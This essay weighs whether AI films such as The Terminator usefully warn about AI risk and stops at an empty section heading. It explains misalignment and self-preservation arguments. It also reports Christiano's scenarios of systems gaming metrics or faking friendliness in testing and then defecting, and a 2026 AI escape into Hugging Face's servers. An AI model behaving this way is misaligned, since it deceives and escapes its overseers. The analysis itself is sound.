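# Whether fiction can usefully warn about AI risk

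## What AI films usually show and what AI safety researchers fear

Films have told stories about artificial intelligence since the 1950s, and many of the best-known show machines turning on people. In recent years some AI researchers have publicly warned about systems that people might be unable to control. Audiences easily confuse these warnings with the films. A British television presenter who interviewed one of these researchers in 2023 admitted to thinking of the Terminator, Skynet and "films that I've seen", according to the BBC's *AI threats*.

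Some people think AI films have warned the public well. Others think the films misdescribe the danger or frighten people about the wrong thing, and some want writers to tell different stories. Judging between these views requires understanding what the films show, what the researchers fear, and what counts as a useful warning.

### The usual plot

In a rogue AI story, an AI system escapes human control and acts against people. In films, people usually build a machine for an important job, often a military one, and give it control of something dangerous. When the machine proves far more capable than they expected, or becomes conscious, they get scared and try to switch it off. It resists, and with the power they gave it, it can kill on a large scale. The rest of the film is a fight, which a small group of people often wins.

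*The Terminator* has nearly all of this in its backstory. As an Associated Press selection of AI films on the American broadcaster WTOP's site summarises it, a military computer system becomes sentient, people try to shut it down, and the system starts a nuclear war. Recent films still use the formula. RTÉ's *Why do so many films show AI going rogue* calls AIs that break through their programming the most familiar trope in AI film, and cites *Atlas* and *The Creator* as examples.

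Stories about creations that rebel against their makers are older than the computer. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a man-made creature turns on its maker, and at the end of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots destroy the people who built them. Cave and Dihal (2018), in *The automaton chronicles*, call rebellion the most potent of all fears about AI and trace it through successive technologies: a murderous spaceship computer during the space race, a self-aware defence network as computers were networked, and sophisticated humanoid robots once AI was in the news.

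These are the films that come up most in arguments about AI risk:

- *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968): HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship, finds out that the astronauts mean to disconnect it and kills most of them.
- *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970): American and Soviet defence computers seize control of the world and end war on their own terms.
- *Blade Runner* (1982): artificial people, almost impossible to tell from real ones, go rogue.
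- *WarGames* (1983): a teenager hacks into a military computer that cannot tell a game from a real nuclear war, and nearly sets one off.
- *The Terminator* (1984): Skynet, a defence system, starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with robots.
- *The Matrix* (1999): machines farm human bodies while people's minds live, unaware, in a simulated world.
- *WALL-E* (2008): people have left all work and thought to machines, and an autopilot holds command of their ship.
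- *Her* (2013): a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system.
- *Ex Machina* (2014): a technology tycoon has an employee judge whether the robot Ava is conscious, and Ava turns on her maker.

Not every AI film is about a war with machines. *Her* has no machine army, and the people in *WALL-E* gave up their independence without a struggle. The machines that do kill people also differ from film to film. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers, separates the malevolent machines of *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* from the subtler and more rational ones of *2001* and *Ex Machina*. So people arguing about "AI films" can misunderstand each other if one side is thinking of Skynet and the other of HAL.

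### How far the stories lean towards fear

In 2019, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, published *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*, a catalogue of AI stories. It sorts English-language Western stories into four pairs, each a hope and a fear that grows out of it. *Scary Robots*, a survey of the British public by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal that used the catalogue as its framework, gives the pairs as follows.

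| Hope | What AI would bring | Paired fear | How the hope goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Longer, healthier lives through new medicine | Inhumanity | People lose their identity and become more machine than human |
| Ease | Freedom from drudgery | Obsolescence | Machines put people out of work |
| Gratification | Pleasure and company in the time set free | Alienation | People come to prefer machines to one another |
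| Dominance | Power over others through new means of defence | Uprising | A people's own AI-enabled power turns on them |

The rogue AI story is one of the eight categories, and it is paired with dominance. A machine strong enough to defeat an enemy is also strong enough to defeat its owner. In their 2018 essay, Cave and Dihal trace this tension to a wish for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". People want perfect servants and soldiers, but machines need minds of their own to fill those roles, and people fear them for having such minds.

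Control seems to determine which half of a pair a story falls into. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report on four workshops with more than 150 experts, describes an analysis of a very large collection of film subtitles. Control, or the loss of it, kept recurring in the films about AI.

The catalogue cannot show whether the stories are mostly pessimistic, because it pairs every hope with exactly one fear. The Royal Society report found that popular portrayals in the English-speaking West ran to both extremes, wildly hopeful and melodramatically bleak. Cave and Dihal likewise observe that every robot rebel has a benevolent counterpart, such as C-3PO in *Star Wars*. But people seem to remember the bleak stories. World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023) cites *Interstellar* as a film in which AI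 cooperates with people, and adds that such cases are hard to find. A scholar who examined more than 50 films for the book *AI in the Movies* wrote in The Conversation that fear of AI had stayed "remarkably consistent" while other preoccupations came and went.

AI is more varied in a wider sample of fiction. For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) worked with Japanese critics and writers to select 115 fictional AI systems, scored each on nine characteristics and used a statistical method to sort them into four types: human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles and equipment, and infrastructure. The results show that a good deal of fictional AI is not a hostile character, but not how common hostile machines are, because the team chose the systems partly for their diversity. Portrayals also vary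 by country. According to the Royal Society report, Japanese fiction more often presents an AI as a friend or a tool, as in the *Astro Boy* comics. Fear is probably the dominant mood of the famous Western films, but there is much less reason to think it dominates AI fiction as a whole.

What AI films usually show depends partly on storytelling and commercial pressures that have nothing to do with how dangerous AI is. Conflict makes stories interesting, and a story about a perfect world would be dull. Studios also prefer projects that resemble past successes, which the Royal Society report gives as one reason the *Terminator* series has lasted so long.

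### What the researchers fear

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their makers did not intend. It covers many dangers. The Center for AI Safety, an American organisation that coordinated a public warning by prominent researchers in 2023, listed weapons, misinformation and growing dependence on machines among its disaster scenarios, and used *WALL-E* to illustrate the last. The concern closest to the rogue AI story has three steps.

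The first is about goals. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They supply examples and a way to score the system's attempts, and an automatic process adjusts the system until it scores well. The system ends up pursuing whatever earned the score, which can differ from what its developers or users intended. This mismatch is called misalignment. In an example from the BBC, someone tells a system to make sure that its answer matches a text document, and the system changes the document, which follows the instruction but defeats its purpose. Sometimes this happens because the instruction was unclear, and sometimes because the system was clever enough to find a shortcut nobody had thought of.

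A mistake like that does little harm if a person notices and corrects it, but the second step gives a reason why correction might become difficult. Instrumental convergence is the argument that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to avoid shutdown and gain resources. Whether a system's goal is to cure malaria or to make a very large number of paperclips, it has a reason to prevent its shutdown whenever it is more likely to achieve that goal if it keeps running. It also has a reason to gain money, computing power and influence, because they raise the chances of success at almost anything.

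The argument has limits. If other people or machines would bring about G just as well, *p* equals *q* and the reason to resist disappears. If resistance is likely to fail or have serious drawbacks, the reason may be too weak to matter. The comparison also assumes a system that pursues outcomes with some consistency and takes account of its own future. Eden cites two versions of the claim. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro suggested in 2008 that self-preservation may be a basic drive of AI systems, though Eden notes that his version rests on several assumptions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that self-preservation could emerge in a very capable system without anyone programming it.

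The third step is capability, because a system with a reason to resist its operators is a serious threat only if it can succeed. Discussion of this step often focuses on superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 paper quoted in *The human era is ending* (Gray, 2023), Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good also claimed in the paper that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

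AI safety researchers fear a system that pursues the wrong goal, has reasons to stop people from correcting it, and is able to stop them. At worst, such a system poses an existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. That loss includes futures in which people survive but can never again decide what happens to them.

The argument that AI is dangerous doesn't require the machine to hate anyone. Eden reports that nearly all careful accounts of the danger reject the robot uprising and locate the risk in indifference, where people come to harm because the system doesn't take their interests into account. Machines resist shutdown in both the films and the argument, but usually for different reasons.

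A person can accept the first of the three steps and doubt the other two, because misalignment is a familiar engineering problem in systems that threaten nobody's survival. Experts disagree as well. The BBC reported that, at the time of the 2023 warning, two of the three scientists whom journalists call the "godfathers of AI" were worried, and the third dismissed such prophecies of doom as nonsense.

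### What a useful warning has to do

A flood siren saves lives only if a flood is coming and people hear the siren, take it seriously, leave their houses, and go to high ground rather than somewhere more dangerous. A film about AI has to meet five equivalent conditions to be a useful warning.

1. It describes a real danger. The details can be invented, but the way in which things go wrong has to resemble something that could happen.
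2. It reaches people. A large audience may matter less than the right one, if the right one includes officials and engineers.
3. People believe it. Nobody has to think that Skynet exists. Viewers do have to come away more convinced, or clearer in their minds, that a danger of that kind is possible.
4. It leads to action, such as a law, a research programme, a change in a design or a decision not to build something.
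5. The action helps, in the sense that it makes the danger smaller.

The value of the other conditions depends on the first, because a film that gets the danger wrong does more harm if it reaches and convinces a large audience. The Royal Society report lists some possible harms of false fears: heavy regulation that stifles useful work, official time spent on problems that need no rules, and public debate that overlooks existing problems such as bias and loss of privacy. But fear is not always harmful. Some workshop participants thought that frightening stories about nuclear power had helped make safety part of that industry's culture.

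A single film need not meet all five conditions by itself. It might only make a minister willing to listen to a researcher, who would then explain the danger accurately. That would still help, but the effect would be hard to measure, because an official who mentions a film when explaining a decision may have had other reasons and might have decided the same way without seeing it.

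## The case that popular films are useful warnings

People who defend popular films as warnings argue that the films get the danger roughly right, despite the time travel and gunfights, and that almost everyone already knows the story. They rarely claim that the films are realistic. If this argument is correct, people who worry about AI should build on the films instead of apologising for them.

### The likeness between Skynet and the real concern

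The essay *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (2022) makes this case at length. The pseudonymous author skluug posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. The essay responds to a March 2021 podcast in which the journalist Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked another journalist, Kelsey Piper, whether the danger was "for real". Piper said that AI risk doesn't look much like the film, and that stories about robots that loathe humanity had damaged work on the subject. She thought the cigarette company Philip Morris was a better comparison.

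skluug would have answered yes, leaving out the time travel, because the film and the real concern share two premises:

1. People may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves.
2. That AI may not share their goals.

The essay argues that both premises are plausible, and that together they explain why writers keep inventing rogue AI stories and why real AI might be dangerous. A listener who brings up Skynet therefore already understands the main point. An expert who replies that the real problem is nothing like that discards a sound starting point and makes the listener feel stupid.

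The two premises explain what the worry is, but not how likely a disaster is or why an AI with different goals would harm people instead of ignoring them. Researchers use instrumental convergence to explain why it would harm people. skluug considers this an optional detail in a short summary, and adds that Skynet has this kind of motive anyway, since it attacks when people try to switch it off. The essay's explanation for why there are so many rogue AI stories is weaker, because studios have commercial reasons to make them.

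skluug also calls it dishonest, though not deliberately deceptive, to deny the likeness. skluug suspects that people who do so reason backwards: because the public finds the plot crazy and they don't want it to find the risk crazy too, they say that the two are different. An expert who says that AI risk is not like *The Terminator* and then describes machines wiping out humanity can leave listeners wondering whether they have misunderstood or whether the expert is hiding something. Even a real difference may not be reassuring. Human fighters hold their own against Skynet but would have much less chance against a superintelligence, so on that point it would be more accurate to say that AI risk is worse than *The Terminator*.

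Finally, skluug thought that the denial wastes publicity and that advocates should use the fame of rogue AI stories. Supporters of asteroid defence benefited in a similar way from two asteroid films in the 1990s.

Yglesias agreed in *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022), published in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He argued that most people remember the wrong part of the films. The AI risk is in a few lines of dialogue about what Skynet does off screen and has nothing to do with Arnold Schwarzenegger's android. Yglesias thought Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* treats the problem better, but that most people will never read it, and he admitted that he had skimmed it himself.

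Yglesias also thought the films show why stopping dangerous research is hard. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor tries to prevent Skynet by destroying the research that leads to it, and the third film reveals that she only delayed it. He found this realistic, because rival armed forces would continue the work whatever happened to one laboratory, and a national ban would give China the lead. He concluded that somebody has to solve the technical problem of building a safe system. He did not discuss whether rival governments might agree on limits.

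One of his arguments is poor. AI researchers who dismiss the danger complain about the *Terminator* films, and he took this as good evidence that worried researchers should embrace them. But those researchers would complain just as much if the films were spreading a false idea.

Yglesias thought a film could be useful just by starting a conversation about AI risk. When a stranger asks an AI safety researcher whether the job is about the Terminator, he advised, the researcher should say "Basically!", rule out androids with shotguns, describe what Skynet did, and recommend a book. He also wanted a hit film of Isaac Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel*, whose robots have built-in laws against harming people, because journalists could then explain why such laws wouldn't work. He was not sure that public awareness mattered much, but thought the films were a good way to raise it if it did.

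The public compares real AI to *The Terminator* without prompting. In July 2026 an OpenAI system escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Kellman and Bahr (2026) report in *James Cameron tried to warn us* that "Skynet Day" became shorthand for 22 July. But people make the same comparison about quite different dangers. Kellman and Bahr also quote a Reddit user who learned of Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks people by how likely they are to be militants, and announced that Skynet had arrived. The American general Paul Selva spoke in 2016 of a "Terminator conundrum" about weapons that could make life-or-death decisions before anyone had agreed on the rules. Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?* uses Skynet to argue for laws that keep humans in nuclear decisions. A person can worry about all these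 serious subjects without having heard of misalignment, so the researcher in Yglesias's imagined conversation still has to explain it.

### Whether the comparison makes the risk sound silly

Many experts avoid comparing AI risk to The Terminator because they fear ridicule. An official or engineer who hears the comparison may stop listening, or may assume that the speaker got the idea from a film. skluug replied that people find the plot silly largely because it involves an AI exterminating humanity, and an advocate who fears that outcome cannot leave it out. People will always be sceptical when they first hear that something they have never thought about is enormously important, and an advocate can avoid this only by making the danger sound smaller. skluug thinks it is better to admit with good humour that the claim sounds crazy and then stick to it.

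After readers objected, the author later conceded that the charge of dishonesty had been too idealistic, because whether one thing is "like" another is a matter of judgement, and busy people often decide whether to listen before anyone can explain the details. The author also accepted that the best approach depends on the audience. One reader had argued that machine learning engineers and policy staff were most likely to be put off, because their jobs favour practical people. The author also agreed that the essay should have limited its claim to existential risk from misalignment, since nobody would say that a biased algorithm is like *The Terminator*.

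The author called the killer robots the essay's most obvious weakness. Someone who hears "yes, like Terminator" will probably picture a metal humanoid trampling on skulls, when they should picture researchers working on a technical problem. They may also conclude that the danger lies in robot bodies, or that brave people could win a war against the machines.

The author still defended the comparison, arguing that if making AI safe requires a lot of public money, voters will have to understand the problem, and one listener who is shocked into caring may be worth more than ten who politely agree. Nobody in the discussion had tested this. One reader reported that people easily separated the time travel and robots from the real concern, especially if he pointed out the differences at once, but that is one person's experience. The concessions leave a narrower claim than the essay's title: the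 comparison can help with a general audience if the speaker immediately explains which part of the film applies.

### Films as rehearsals

Andrew Maynard, who studies the risks of new technologies at Arizona State University, defends films on different grounds in *Sci-fi movies are the secret weapon that could help Silicon Valley* (2018). He writes that films are notoriously unreliable about science, but he values them because their plots depend on how people and technology affect each other. Viewers can watch a social mistake unfold, and discuss it, before anyone makes it in real life.

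In *Jurassic Park*, scientists are so busy asking whether they can recreate dinosaurs that they never ask whether they should. In *Ex Machina*, a rich entrepreneur who answers to nobody and can't see his own limits builds Ava, a machine that understands people better than they understand themselves. Viewers can learn from his arrogance even if nobody could build Ava. Maynard says a real lip-reading system, from researchers at Google and DeepMind, calls for the same kind of thinking. It could help people who have trouble speaking aloud, but combined with long-range cameras, it could also let someone spy on private conversations, much as HAL does in *2001*.

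Films might help because ordinary risk assessment concentrates on what people can measure and control. As Maynard said in an interview republished by Cinema Without Borders, new technologies also threaten things that are hard to measure, such as people's identity, beliefs and sense of justice. Films attract people from across society, so they give engineers and everyone else something in common to talk about.

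Maynard's book on the subject uses twelve films, leaves out both *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and is not meant to raise an alarm. Its closing message is "Don't Panic", and he thinks it would be irresponsible to slow technologies down simply because an imagined future is frightening. His approach suits dangers that come from vanity, secrecy or haste among the people building AI, but it is less helpful with a danger that careful, well-meaning developers could create without noticing. He gives no example of a company that changed its plans after this sort of discussion, and he accepts that films alone are not enough.

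### What the film-makers say they were doing

James Cameron, who directed and co-wrote *The Terminator*, now describes it as a warning. In a 2023 interview, he said, "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen" (CTV News, *'I warned you guys in 1984,' 'Terminator' filmmaker James Cameron says*). He may have been half joking, and BGR's *Avatar Director James Cameron's Prediction About AI Is Terrifying* calls the line a quip.

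James Cameron's account of the origins of *The Terminator* hardly mentions AI. In BFI's *The Terminator came to me in a dream*, he recalls lying ill with a fever in Rome in 1981 and dreaming of a chrome skeleton emerging from a fire. The Terminator owed as much to the killers in slasher films as to science fiction. The real danger Cameron had in mind was nuclear war, which he considered likely, and he thought people who acted as if the threat didn't exist were delusional. CBR reports that he has also said the story "isn't about machines" but about people losing their compassion. Kellman and Bahr think it unlikely that he was sounding an alarm the way Kathryn Bigelow did with her recent nuclear film *A House of Dynamite*.

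A film can warn people even if its maker only wanted to scare them. Cameron's views matter more when people cite him as an authority, because his worries only partly match those of AI safety researchers, whose argument does not depend on AI being used as a weapon or taught vices such as greed. He told CTV News that the biggest danger was the weaponisation of AI. He thought countries would start an arms race and computers would fight too fast for people to intervene. He also said that companies developing AI for profit were "teaching greed" and those developing it for defence were "teaching paranoia".

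At other times Cameron has come closer to the researchers:

- In December 2022 he asked on a podcast whether people really wanted to be "fighting something smarter than us", SlashFilm reported.
- In 2025 he said that society was doing too little to put the brakes on machine superintelligence, according to Ferguson and Freri, in *James Cameron opens up on AI, future Terminator films*.
- More recently he has said that people cannot agree on which values to give a superintelligence, according to Andronic (2026), in *James Cameron*.

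The disagreement over values is a real difficulty, but resolving it would not eliminate misalignment, which can arise in training. Cameron does not oppose AI altogether. The Blaze notes that he joined the board of Stability AI, a British AI company, in September 2024.

Gale Anne Hurd, who produced and co-wrote *The Terminator*, makes a bigger claim for storytellers, saying at a horror film festival in 2018 that they think about things scientists "aren't even considering". She said that Stephen Hawking had started worrying about AI only about two and a half years before his death, and remembered telling Cameron, "If he'd only watched *The Terminator*", according to SlashFilm's *'Terminator' Co-Creator Gale Anne Hurd Thinks The Tech Industry Should Take A*. Her claim is unfair to scientists, since I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion nineteen years before the film came out.

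Hurd also suggested that technologists should take something like doctors' Hippocratic Oath to do no harm, and learn to think about unintended consequences. This is closer to misalignment than Cameron's arms race is, but her concerns are broad too. She has since complained that AI companies take creative work without permission and are trying to put artists out of business, Screen Daily reports.

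### Stories that prevent what they foretell

Cameron complains that nobody listened to him. The science fiction writer David Brin thinks that people often listen to stories that warn of disaster, and that the successes are easy to miss because the disasters never happen. He uses the term "self-preventing prophecy" for a story that prevents what it predicts.

Brin's main example in *George Orwell and the Self-Preventing Prophecy* is *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Orwell's 1949 novel about a state that watches everyone. Brin believes the book made millions of readers determined to resist "Big Brother". When cameras did spread, people pointed them at the powerful as well, and the tyranny in the novel did not arrive. He makes similar claims for *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail-Safe*, about accidental nuclear war, and for *Soylent Green*, about environmental ruin. Such warnings can work without any single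 leader acting on them. In *Our Favorite Cliché*, Brin describes how a great many people think hard about a danger and then make at least a little effort throughout their lives to prevent it.

Brin admits that nobody can ever prove these works made a difference. If a disaster doesn't happen, the warning may have succeeded or it may have been a false alarm. To credit Orwell, a historian would have to show that Western countries would otherwise have become surveillance states, and that the novel did more to prevent this than courts, elections or the example of the Soviet Union. Brin instead makes the weaker claim that such works undeniably made large numbers of people pay attention to particular dangers. This is much easier to defend, but people can pay attention to a danger for decades without doing anything about it.

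*The Terminator* was hugely famous, yet in 2022 skluug asked why one of the best-known threats in fiction was also among the most neglected problems in reality. skluug blames the neglect on experts who disowned the film. The film's fame may also have made the neglect worse by leading people to think of the danger as fiction. A decision traceable to a particular film would be better evidence than either guess. Brin (2016) offers one, saying that *WarGames* disturbed President Ronald Reagan so much that he ordered an investigation of computer security.

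## The case that films misdescribe the danger

Some of the people who most dislike *The Terminator* think AI could kill everyone. They don't mind that the film is frightening, but they object that it gives viewers the wrong idea of what would go wrong, which experts then have to spend time correcting.

### Hatred, robot bodies and open war

In the interview that skluug transcribes, Kelsey Piper called the plot in which robots loathe humanity ridiculous, and said that people who have it in mind when they hear about AI risk will think AI risk is ridiculous too.

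Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for more than twenty years that superintelligence could be catastrophic, made a similar complaint on a podcast in 2018. He said that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article, and that nobody sensible on his side thinks computer chips will defy the laws of physics and spontaneously want to hurt people. He expects harm to have ordinary causes, such as a system that pursues the wrong goal and finds people in its way. skluug disputes that Skynet hates anyone, but some other fictional machines do hate people.

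The motive matters because it affects what would make a machine safe. If the danger is hatred, a machine without feelings is harmless. In 2015 a teacher put a similar view to the physicist Stephen Hawking. The Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* records that the teacher's classes kept having what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation", in which the teacher would tell them that the media exaggerated the danger. The teacher's argument was that software has no motives and no evil morality, and that the real problem was the unpredictability of any complicated code. Hawking agreed about malice but still thought a superintelligent system could be very dangerous, because it would be extremely good at achieving goals that might not match ours. In the World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015), he compares people to ants whose nest is in the way of a hydroelectric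 project run by an engineer who doesn't hate ants. The teacher had corrected the films' mistake about motives, but it doesn't follow that the danger is exaggerated.

Critics also object that films present the danger as coming from robot bodies. A capable AI system without a body could still break into computers, or pay or persuade people to help it. Someone who expects metal soldiers may watch the robot factories and ignore a program running in a data centre. They may also think that refusing to arm robots could keep people safe, though it would do little to stop the program.

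The journalist Dylan Matthews wrote a Vox article titled "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." According to skluug, Matthews got the film's plot wrong at the start, then spent most of the article on two scenarios by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano doubts the stereotype of a malicious system that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

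In his first scenario, AI systems become very good at hitting measurable targets, which gradually diverge from what people want. Police forces, for example, can count reported crimes more easily than crimes prevented. A system that aims to reduce the count might prevent crime, but it might also suppress complaints, hide police failures and give the public a false sense of security. Companies would pursue profit in the same way, and governments would pursue the appearance of solving problems. People would correct the worst cases until the whole arrangement became too complicated for them to understand. Many would get richer in the meantime, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

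The second scenario is more violent. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that wanted influence for its own purposes would have reason to score well, because people would trust it with more. Testing for friendly behaviour might only select systems that are good at seeming friendly. Such systems could do useful work for years, then stop cooperating during a war or a serious cyberattack, when many automated systems fail together and people can no longer recover.

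Matthews's argument is strong for the first scenario, which has no robot war and hardly any events to film, but weaker for the second. He took "influence" to mean persuading people, but Christiano later explained that he meant power in general, with control of the military as a central example. Christiano also wrote that if AI improves fast enough, his expectations look more like the stereotype. A disaster might look nothing like *The Terminator*, but the headline's claim that it won't is too strong.

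### Why a story is not evidence

Yudkowsky's objection would apply even to a film that got the motives and the machines right. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he describes people who treat an invented story as if it were an observed case that makes a prediction more likely. He had already named the mistake in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*.

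Something is evidence for a claim if people would be more likely to see it when the claim is true than when it is false. Smoke is evidence of fire because there is usually much less smoke without one. A film about a robot war fails this test, because studios would make it whether or not a robot war was coming. In terms of odds:

odds after seeing the film = odds before × (chance of the film if a war is coming ÷ chance of the film if no war is coming)

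The two chances are about the same, so the fraction is about 1 and the odds don't change. A novelist who has studied the subject might know something useful, which would push the fraction a little above 1. But the evidence would then be the novelist's knowledge, and readers should ask for that instead of relying on the plot. Famous successes don't help much either. One commenter on the essay noted that people remember Jules Verne's fairly accurate travel time to the Moon but forget the space pirates who navigate by slide rule.

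Yudkowsky thinks people treat the *Terminator* films as though they happened on another planet much like Earth, even though hardly anyone believes films are true. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the day Skynet turns on humanity in *Terminator 2*, but people who hear about a plan to build a very smart AI still ask whether that led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. He once caught himself treating a novel this way. When someone cited a Vernor Vinge character as a reason to doubt that brain implants would make people much cleverer, Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character didn't exist.

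He thinks films do most of their damage before anyone weighs the evidence, by determining which futures people consider at all. He measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. As an illustration, a future as specific as the one in *The Matrix* might be one of 2<sup>100</sup> possibilities. The first 98 bits would reduce these to four, and a few more would settle the matter. Someone who starts by asking whether machines will keep people in capsules has ruled out nearly all the alternatives without the evidence to do so, which is why he doesn't regard the question as a harmless way to begin.

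Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot child. He compares this to asking whether a government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich, because both questions leave out every other option. A conversation that begins with *The Matrix* tends to be about who would win the war, and is less likely to cover how many kinds of mind people might build or how much depends on how they build the first ones. Yudkowsky supports this with general findings about how small cues affect judgement, but he had no study of film audiences.

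### The odds of a ten-step plot

Storytellers have to choose one outcome, even where a forecaster would assign probabilities to many. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which a hero boards an alien spaceship and is carrying a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent probability and a black discus with 45 per cent probability. Nobody would read a whole novel written this way, so the author has to keep choosing single outcomes until the end.

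Each step that a plot depends on makes the whole plot less likely. Suppose that a film has ten steps, such as an army building a defence AI, giving it control of weapons and then trying to switch it off. If each step is 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 per cent. A viewer who correctly judged each scene to be likely could still wrongly conclude that the whole story is likely. An eleventh, equally likely step would reduce the chance to about 9 per cent, even if the extra detail made the film more convincing.

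The steps of real plots usually depend on each other. An army that has built a defence AI is more likely to give it weapons than one that hasn't. If each step is 95 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, a plot with ten steps has about a 60 per cent chance of happening. This dependence makes the viewer's mistake smaller but doesn't remove it.

The calculation is a good reason not to believe in Skynet, but it doesn't justify ignoring misalignment, because a low chance for the plot doesn't mean a low chance of disaster. If the catastrophe needs only three of the ten independent steps, its chance is 51 per cent, and other routes could lead to the same result. Christiano says that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely, yet he still expects things to go badly if training regularly produces systems that seek influence and nobody can remove them. Analysts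 can describe several routes, as *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) does for a future in which the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly, but a two-hour film usually has room for only one.

### Villains, fair fights and survivors

The needs of drama push many films toward similar errors, so people can't correct for them simply by ignoring the details. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom gave the name "good-story bias" to the tendency to rate a future as likely because it makes a satisfying plot. He reasoned that much of what people hear about the future comes from fiction, so futures that suit fiction may feel familiar and therefore realistic.

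Drama needs a visible villain, because audiences want someone to fear and defeat, but Christiano's first scenario has only officials and executives watching their figures improve. Drama also needs a fight that the heroes have some chance of winning. Yudkowsky complains that *The Matrix* makes people imagine a long struggle against robot armies, when a superintelligence might win almost at once with technology that people don't have. And someone usually has to survive so that the audience can follow them to the end. Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning and nobody takes its place. He thought this might be much more probable than heroes driving off an invasion, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested Poul Anderson's short story "Murphy's Hall" as something close, and added that publishers had seldom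 reprinted it.

Casting AI as a villain makes films too pessimistic. In them, a machine that becomes intelligent turns murderous almost automatically, whereas a real system with a slightly wrong goal may only annoy its users. Engineers may also find the fault in testing and fix it, though this would offer a film little drama.

Films are too hopeful because they show a fair fight and leave a survivor. The danger becomes visible while people can still resist, and brave people get a second chance. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a 2022 essay, describes the threat as like the *Terminator* films without the time travel or "the part where humans win".

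These errors affect different decisions, so they don't cancel out. Viewers who expect every intelligent machine to become a murderer may oppose useful and fairly safe systems, while those who expect a fair fight may think people can wait to act until something goes wrong. But if a misaligned superintelligence would win quickly, the only useful precautions are those taken before it exists.

Bostrom suggests that people who suspect themselves of good-story bias should give more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones. He thinks this might raise their overall estimate of existential risk, because they may have dismissed dull ways humanity could end. But being boring doesn't make a prediction true. Bostrom also only supposes that films shape people's sense of what is realistic, and he calls the research on risk perception messy. People may underestimate the risk of extinction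 for reasons unrelated to films. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases* notes that humanity has never experienced an extinction, and that people tend to treat the small disasters they have known as the worst that can happen, as when they build on a flood plain after the minor floods stop.

### Whether a story can help without being evidence

Defenders of fiction reasonably reply that a story can supply a hypothesis or show readers a possibility they had never considered, and that readers can look for evidence elsewhere. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay made similar points. One asked whether a writer on AI could mention *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel in which an AI's moral programming breaks down in conditions its designer hadn't foreseen. The novel would illustrate how such a failure could happen, without pretending that it had. Another thought this acceptable in informal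 writing if the writer labels the novel as fiction and also offers real evidence. A third pointed out that people who read no science fiction often imagine the future as the present with jetpacks, because they haven't come across a hundred other versions.

We can test this reply by removing the story and seeing whether an argument remains. Isaac Asimov's robots have built-in laws that forbid them to let people come to harm through inaction. Some time after reading the stories, a commenter realised that robots who followed this rule would have to lock everyone in padded cells, because people come to harm by climbing rocks, eating ice cream and having babies. Arguments about misaligned AI seemed reasonable rather than crazy when the commenter later met them. The commenter worked out this consequence from Asimov's rule, and anyone can check the reasoning without reading the stories.

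HAL passes the test fairly well, because a real system with a mission would also have a reason to prevent its own shutdown. The human farms in *The Matrix* fail it. The machines farm people for electricity, which Eden considers highly unlikely, because farming people costs far more than the electricity is worth. Film-makers can show events that could never happen, so a film alone proves only that someone could imagine its plot. skluug's use of Skynet also passes, because people can defend the two premises behind it without mentioning the film.

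Even a good fictional example can distort people's judgement in ways that don't depend on the evidence. One commenter gave talks about possible self-replicating killing machines in space and mentioned the "berserkers" in Fred Saberhagen's novels. Some listeners did not take the danger very seriously, and the commenter suspected that a reference to science fiction makes a whole argument sound like science fiction. The commenter also worried that a vivid example could make a risk seem more likely than it is.

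The reply is right, but it is a better defense of wide reading than of blockbusters. Someone who has read about a hundred different futures has many hypotheses to compare, but four films about robot uprisings mostly repeat the same one.

### Yoshua Bengio's change of view

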